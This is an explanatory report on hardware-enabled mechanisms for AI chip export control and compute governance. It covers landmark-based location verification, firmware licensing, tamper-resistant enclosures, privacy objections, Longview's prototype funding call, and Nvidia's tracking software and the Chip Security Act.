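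O'Gara and colleagues concentrate on a method that Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* in 2024. It relies on landmarks, which are secure servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs the message with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

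maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the landmark. Congestion, indirect routes and the chip's processing time can only add to the delay, which makes the circle around the landmark larger, but the chip is still inside it. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

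A stricter version of the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. At that speed, the same 5-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 750 kilometers. The table applies both speeds to three pairs of places that Brass and Aarne mention as examples of population centers near borders. For each pair, it shows how quickly a reply must reach a landmark in the first place to rule out that the chip is in the second.

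| Landmark | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Longest round trip at fiber speed | Longest round trip at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |

A 5-millisecond reply to a landmark in Seoul would therefore rule out Qingdao if we assume the signal travels at fiber speed, but not if we assume light speed. Brass and Aarne tested the stricter light-speed standard on real network data and found that it would often fail to clear correctly located chips, perhaps in more than half of cases.

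This trouble comes mainly from the internet, where data rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne cite an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At fiber speed, 356 milliseconds corresponds to a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometers. No two points on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement would not rule out any location. For the method to work, landmarks have to be close to the chips and have good connections.

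Proving that a chip is outside a restricted country is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. For the easier task, Brass and Aarne think a few landmarks would be enough for each region far from China and Russia, such as the Americas and Africa. East Asia and Eastern Europe would need many more. They estimate that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is cheap compared with the other three mechanisms, which makes location verification the best candidate for early use.

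The system must withstand false timing, attacks on the landmarks and theft of the chip's private key. A regulator can handle slow replies by treating any chip that fails to answer in time as unverified. Replies that arrive sooner than the regulator's model of the network allows are more serious, because they can make a chip appear closer than it is. IAPS still expects the method to deter most covert adversaries, who will spend heavily to break a rule but want to avoid being caught, especially if regulators also kept a register of who owns each chip.

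A stolen key would let another device answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. O'Gara and colleagues see the central question as how accurate timing can be near restricted countries, where accuracy is most important. They also ask how the method could work in data centers kept offline for security.

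### Licenses that run out

The fourth mechanism, offline licensing, would make a chip stop or slow down unless its owner kept getting permission to use it. Kulp's RAND paper divides such a system into three parts. A license is a small digital file that permits a certain amount of work. A meter records how much work the chip has done. A throttle restricts the chip once it has done the permitted amount. The system is "offline" because the chip can check a license without contacting the regulator.

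The detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a license and checks the regulator's signature, which shows that the license is genuine.
2. It checks that the device ID in the license matches its own, so that an owner cannot share one license among many chips.
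3. It checks that the license's serial number is higher than any it has accepted before, so that an owner cannot use a license twice.
4. It records the serial number permanently and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz goes through 1.7 billion cycles a second, so a 30-day license would need to allow:

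1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second × 86,400 seconds per day × 30 days ≈ 4.4 × 10^15 cycles

Petrie's example license is smaller, at 10^15 cycles, and would last just under seven days at that speed. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips takes about 29 days, so a developer with 30-day licenses could finish it without asking the regulator for permission again. With Petrie's smaller licenses, the developer would need five for each chip, or half a million in total. If the regulator issued each chip one license at a time, it would have four chances to stop the run after it started.

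Short licenses have a technical drawback as well as an administrative one. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore, and estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last eight years with 30-day licenses but less than two with the smaller licenses. In the basic design, the owner also loses whatever is left of a license when the chip loses power.

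O'Gara and colleagues leave open which quantities a chip should meter. In summarizing Petrie's case for clock cycles, they write that cycles are an effective proxy for the number of operations in training. Petrie makes the narrower claim that cycles are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use, which is enough for a system that only switches chips on or off. Cycles are less useful for enforcing a compute threshold because, at the same clock speed, a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second gets a third more training out of the same license than one that does 3 × 10^14. Combining several meters, which the 2025 paper also suggests, would give a better estimate and make tampering easier to notice.

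Licensing already has commercial precedents, such as Intel processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a license. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could write a first version of licensing for AI chips in three months and a more robust one in six, and that the H100 appeared, judging from Nvidia's public documents, to have the necessary security features. The estimate was rough because the chip's detailed design is not public.

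It is less clear who should issue the licenses. Petrie argues against giving the job to chipmakers because they would have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to refuse a customer. Whoever holds the signing key could also shut down every licensed chip by declining to renew the licenses. Petrie therefore raises the possibility of requiring several regulators, or a share of them such as two-thirds, to sign each license. This could also make licensing more acceptable to countries that do not trust each other.

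A licensing system must withstand forged licenses, altered meters and attempts to disable the throttle. Petrie's design relies on secure boot, a common feature that checks a device's firmware before allowing it to start. Secure boot normally protects a device's owner from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether it would still work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

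## Tampering, privacy and the effort to build prototypes

### The owner as attacker

Like secure boot, most chip security protects a device's owner from others, such as a thief who wants the data or a competitor who wants to copy the design. With a HEM, the owner has the most reason to attack, and can take the chip apart in private and practice on spares. O'Gara and colleagues point out that engineers designed components such as TEEs and secure memory with other attackers in mind. Existing TEEs have known weaknesses that can leak information, and their physical protection does not account for an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects.

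The tools for physical attacks are also getting cheaper. An attacker can use a scanning electron microscope to image a chip's circuits and look for weak points, then use a focused ion beam to add or remove material on the finished chip. With a side-channel attack, an attacker can infer secrets from signals such as small changes in power consumption, without opening the chip. Reports in November 2023 described Chinese factories dismantling gaming graphics cards and rebuilding them for AI data centers. The factories were not attacking a HEM, but their work suggests that altering AI hardware in bulk can be profitable.

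How much protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. The 2025 paper uses three types of adversary from the CNAS report. A minimal adversary spends little on attacks and is very anxious to avoid being caught. A covert adversary will spend heavily but still wants to avoid being caught. An open adversary will spend very heavily and doesn't care who finds out.

Tamper-evident hardware, which leaves traces that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, may be enough to deter a covert adversary. Deterring one who is willing to tamper openly would take tamper-proof hardware, which O'Gara and colleagues define as hardware that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to break. They accept that a perfect guarantee may not be achievable.

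### Sealed enclosures and erased keys

The paper's main physical defense is a sealed enclosure with sensors inside, which could surround a single chip, a server or a rack of servers. In one design, a mesh in the walls detects any attempt to break in. In another, a transmitter fills the enclosure with radio waves and a receiver monitors how they bounce, since a hole or a probe would change the pattern.

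When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases its secret keys, which could include the one the chip needs to start. Some commercial security modules from IBM already erase their keys this way. The attacker then has a chip that will not run and cannot sign false reports. The paper also describes ways to destroy the chip itself, such as igniting a thin layer of reactive particles, called nanothermite, on its surface.

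Sensors need electricity, so an attacker could wait until the chip was unplugged or intercept it during shipping. One answer is to put a battery inside the enclosure and keep the chip powered on its journey, much as shippers keep frozen food cold. Another is to derive a key from the enclosure itself, using a physical unclonable function (PUF). This relies on tiny manufacturing differences that make every enclosure slightly different:

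1. After the enclosure is complete, its sensors measure these differences, and a circuit converts the measurements into a key.
2. The circuit encrypts the chip's secrets with the key but does not store the key.
3. Each time the chip starts, the circuit measures the enclosure again, recreates the key and decrypts the secrets.
4. While the chip runs, the same sensors watch for intrusion. If the readings change, the circuit deletes the key and the decrypted secrets.

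If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, the next measurement produces the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. Vincent Immler, one of the paper's co-authors, published work on a battery-free enclosure of this kind with colleagues in 2018.

Such an enclosure is much harder to build for an AI chip. Most earlier research dealt with smart cards and other small, very low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let all of that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure also keeps out the technicians who repair faulty chips. Enclosing a whole rack would require fewer seals, but to replace one chip, a technician would have to break the seal that protects all of them.

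False alarms are another problem. Even if each enclosure gave a false alarm only once every hundred years on average, a cluster of 100,000 enclosed chips would have nearly three a day, or about 80 during the 29-day training run in the earlier example. If the enclosures erase keys, each alarm takes a chip out of service until someone the regulator trusts can restore it. If they use nanothermite, false alarms during that run would destroy about 80 working chips.

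O'Gara and colleagues note that if AI chips last about three years and each generation fixes the previous one's weaknesses, attackers regularly have to start again. They also suggest varying the design between chips, so that one successful attack would work on only a fraction of them.

### The Clipper chip and the surveillance objection

A chip that reports on its owner also invites political objections. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip for telephone equipment, with a built-in back door that let government agencies access voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. The government argued that this would help it stop terrorists. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and to technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks, and the chip was never widely used. O'Gara and colleagues cite this case and expect similar skepticism about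 HEMs.

Clipper gave access to what people said, while a secure meter would report a number of operations. But both require the buyer to accept a component that serves somebody else's purposes, and to trust that party to respect its limits.

Besides enabling surveillance of citizens, reporting devices could expose companies' trade secrets, and armed forces would be reluctant to put them in their own computers. Leaks could speed up an AI race by revealing developers' breakthroughs to their rivals. An agency that could read reports from every large cluster, or shut the clusters down, would be an obvious target for hackers.

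The paper's first reply is to monitor only high-end data-center chips, and perhaps only where the risk is catastrophic. Few individuals could afford such chips, so this rules out a Clipper-style device in every home. But monitoring could still reach ordinary people's data, because their conversations with chatbots run on the same kind of chip. The paper also concedes that it may become possible to train dangerous models on cheaper hardware. Regulators would then have to extend monitoring to many more devices or accept that it no longer worked.

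A second reply is to disclose as little as possible, ideally with the owner's knowledge and consent. To enforce export controls, for example, a regulator needs to know which country a chip is in but not its address. Limiting disclosure is harder when classifying workloads. O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether a secure processor could classify a workload from performance counters alone or would have to read the chip's memory, and they warn that more access means a greater risk of leaks. Consent offers limited protection, since a regulator would probably treat a refusal as suspicious.

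They also suggest enforcing rules on the chip itself, so that no data has to leave it. This protects well against leaks but makes the concentration of power worse, because a regulator that controls the chip's rules can stop a company's work, not just learn from reports that the company has broken a rule.

For that reason, the most important safeguard is the proposal to require several countries to approve any update. A chip would reject an update signed by only one government, so no government could quietly add a new restriction. But an urgent security fix would need the same approvals, and a government that had found a flaw might prefer to leave it unfixed. The rule also would not protect anyone if all the governments involved wanted more surveillance.

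The remaining safeguards are mostly legal: judicial review, whistleblower protection, and a review of the rules at least yearly. These depend on independent courts and a free press. O'Gara and co-authors note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much HEMs would add. This offers little reassurance to people in countries that do not yet have such surveillance.

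### Longview's call for prototypes

All these designs were only proposals in the 2025 paper. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered money to build some of them. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million and set a deadline of June 6, 2025. The request cites the paper O'Gara co-led, but it has no byline or named contact, so his post at Longview does not show that he wrote or ran it.

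Longview wanted mechanisms that companies could deploy within one to five years. It therefore preferred firmware updates and devices that could be added to existing Nvidia chips over anything that needed a new chip design. It also strongly preferred projects that would publish their results openly.

Location verification came first on its list. Other developers had already built a prototype, but it relied on the server's main processor, which the owner controls. Longview wanted either the Nvidia chip itself to sign the replies or a secure channel to connect the chip to the landmarks. It also wanted someone to find out whether an attacker could extract the key or deceive the system by manipulating delays.

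The target accuracy was roughly 100 to 500 kilometers. An accuracy of 500 kilometers would be enough to show that a chip in Malaysia was not in China, but not to distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

Another priority was to protect model weights with a secure limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store them. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost six days to copy 500 gigabytes, which would give the developer time to notice. Longview was also interested in sensors that could distinguish training from other work by measuring a chip's power use or heat. It offered to fund teams and public competitions to try to break new mechanisms and the security features already in chips such as the H100.

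The most ambitious item was a possible new organization to build flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which James Petrie and three co-authors had described in a 2024 report. A FlexHEG is a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and it can enforce many different rules on the chip without sending private data elsewhere. Longview considered giving the organization $2 million to $10 million to produce working devices within two to three years. The budget for the whole call was also $2 million to $10 million, so a grant near the top of that range would have left almost nothing for other projects.

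Longview has since closed the call. Its page lists no grants, so it is unclear how much of the money Longview awarded or whether anyone founded the FlexHEG organization. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a separate funding round in the second half of 2024, which recommended FlexHEG research projects to the donors Jaan Tallinn and Blake Borgeson and to the Future of Life Institute, Petrie's employer.

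### Whether HEMs could verify a treaty

Longview Philanthropy is more candid than the 2025 paper about which adversaries a HEM can handle. It regards typical private companies as minimal adversaries, whose behavior regulators can verify without HEMs. It thinks open adversaries, such as a rival state, probably cannot be stopped from tampering. It calls covert adversaries the "sweet spot" because a good chance of detection may be enough to deter them.

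This seems to conflict with one of the main reasons for building HEMs. O'Gara and colleagues hope that governments could use them to verify an agreement on advanced AI, and write that neither side should be able to evade the mechanism. Longview mentions a possible treaty between the United States and China, but also gives a rival state as its example of an adversary that HEMs cannot stop.

The two positions are compatible if a state can change from one grade of adversary to another. A government that has signed a treaty and wants the other side to comply has good reason to hide any cheating, so it behaves like a covert adversary for as long as it values the treaty. If it decides to abandon the treaty, it becomes an open adversary. HEMs could then alert the other side but could not make the government comply.

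Such a warning is useful only if it comes early enough. An inspector who checks the seals every three months might find them broken two months after a 29-day training run ended. A state could also spend years secretly learning to defeat the enclosures on a few chips, then open all its enclosures at once. To address this, Longview proposes combining HEMs with inspections, cameras and rules against moving chips or taking them offline. A treaty would need these too, and the alarms would have to reach the other side within days.

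### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Since the call closed, the clearest progress has been Nvidia's work on location verification. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

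Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. That is well within Longview's target and would be enough to tell even Gdansk and Kaliningrad apart, though accuracy is likely to be worse where the network is poor.

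Longview asked for both accuracy and resistance to an owner who wants to cheat. The software's wide use does not demonstrate that resistance. The software also covers only customers who agree to install it, and a smuggler would not agree. Nvidia can learn something from a chip that stops reporting only if it knows who bought the chip and where it should be. The company will also send inspectors to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

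Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department write rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by location or through inventory checks (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

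On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The act was not yet law on December 4.

The chip industry has resisted the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions that of course the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for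 comment. Even so, it is hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible when Nvidia is about to demand it of customers. The objection that tracking is untested is fairer if it refers to owners who tamper with their chips.

The bill may not require a HEM. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed acceptable methods including timed replies to a landmark server, regular on-site audits, and periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company that kept secure control of the chips. If the final law keeps these options, chipmakers could comply through inspections and paperwork, and would have little legal reason to pay for the sealed enclosures and protected keys that the 2025 paper describes as necessary.
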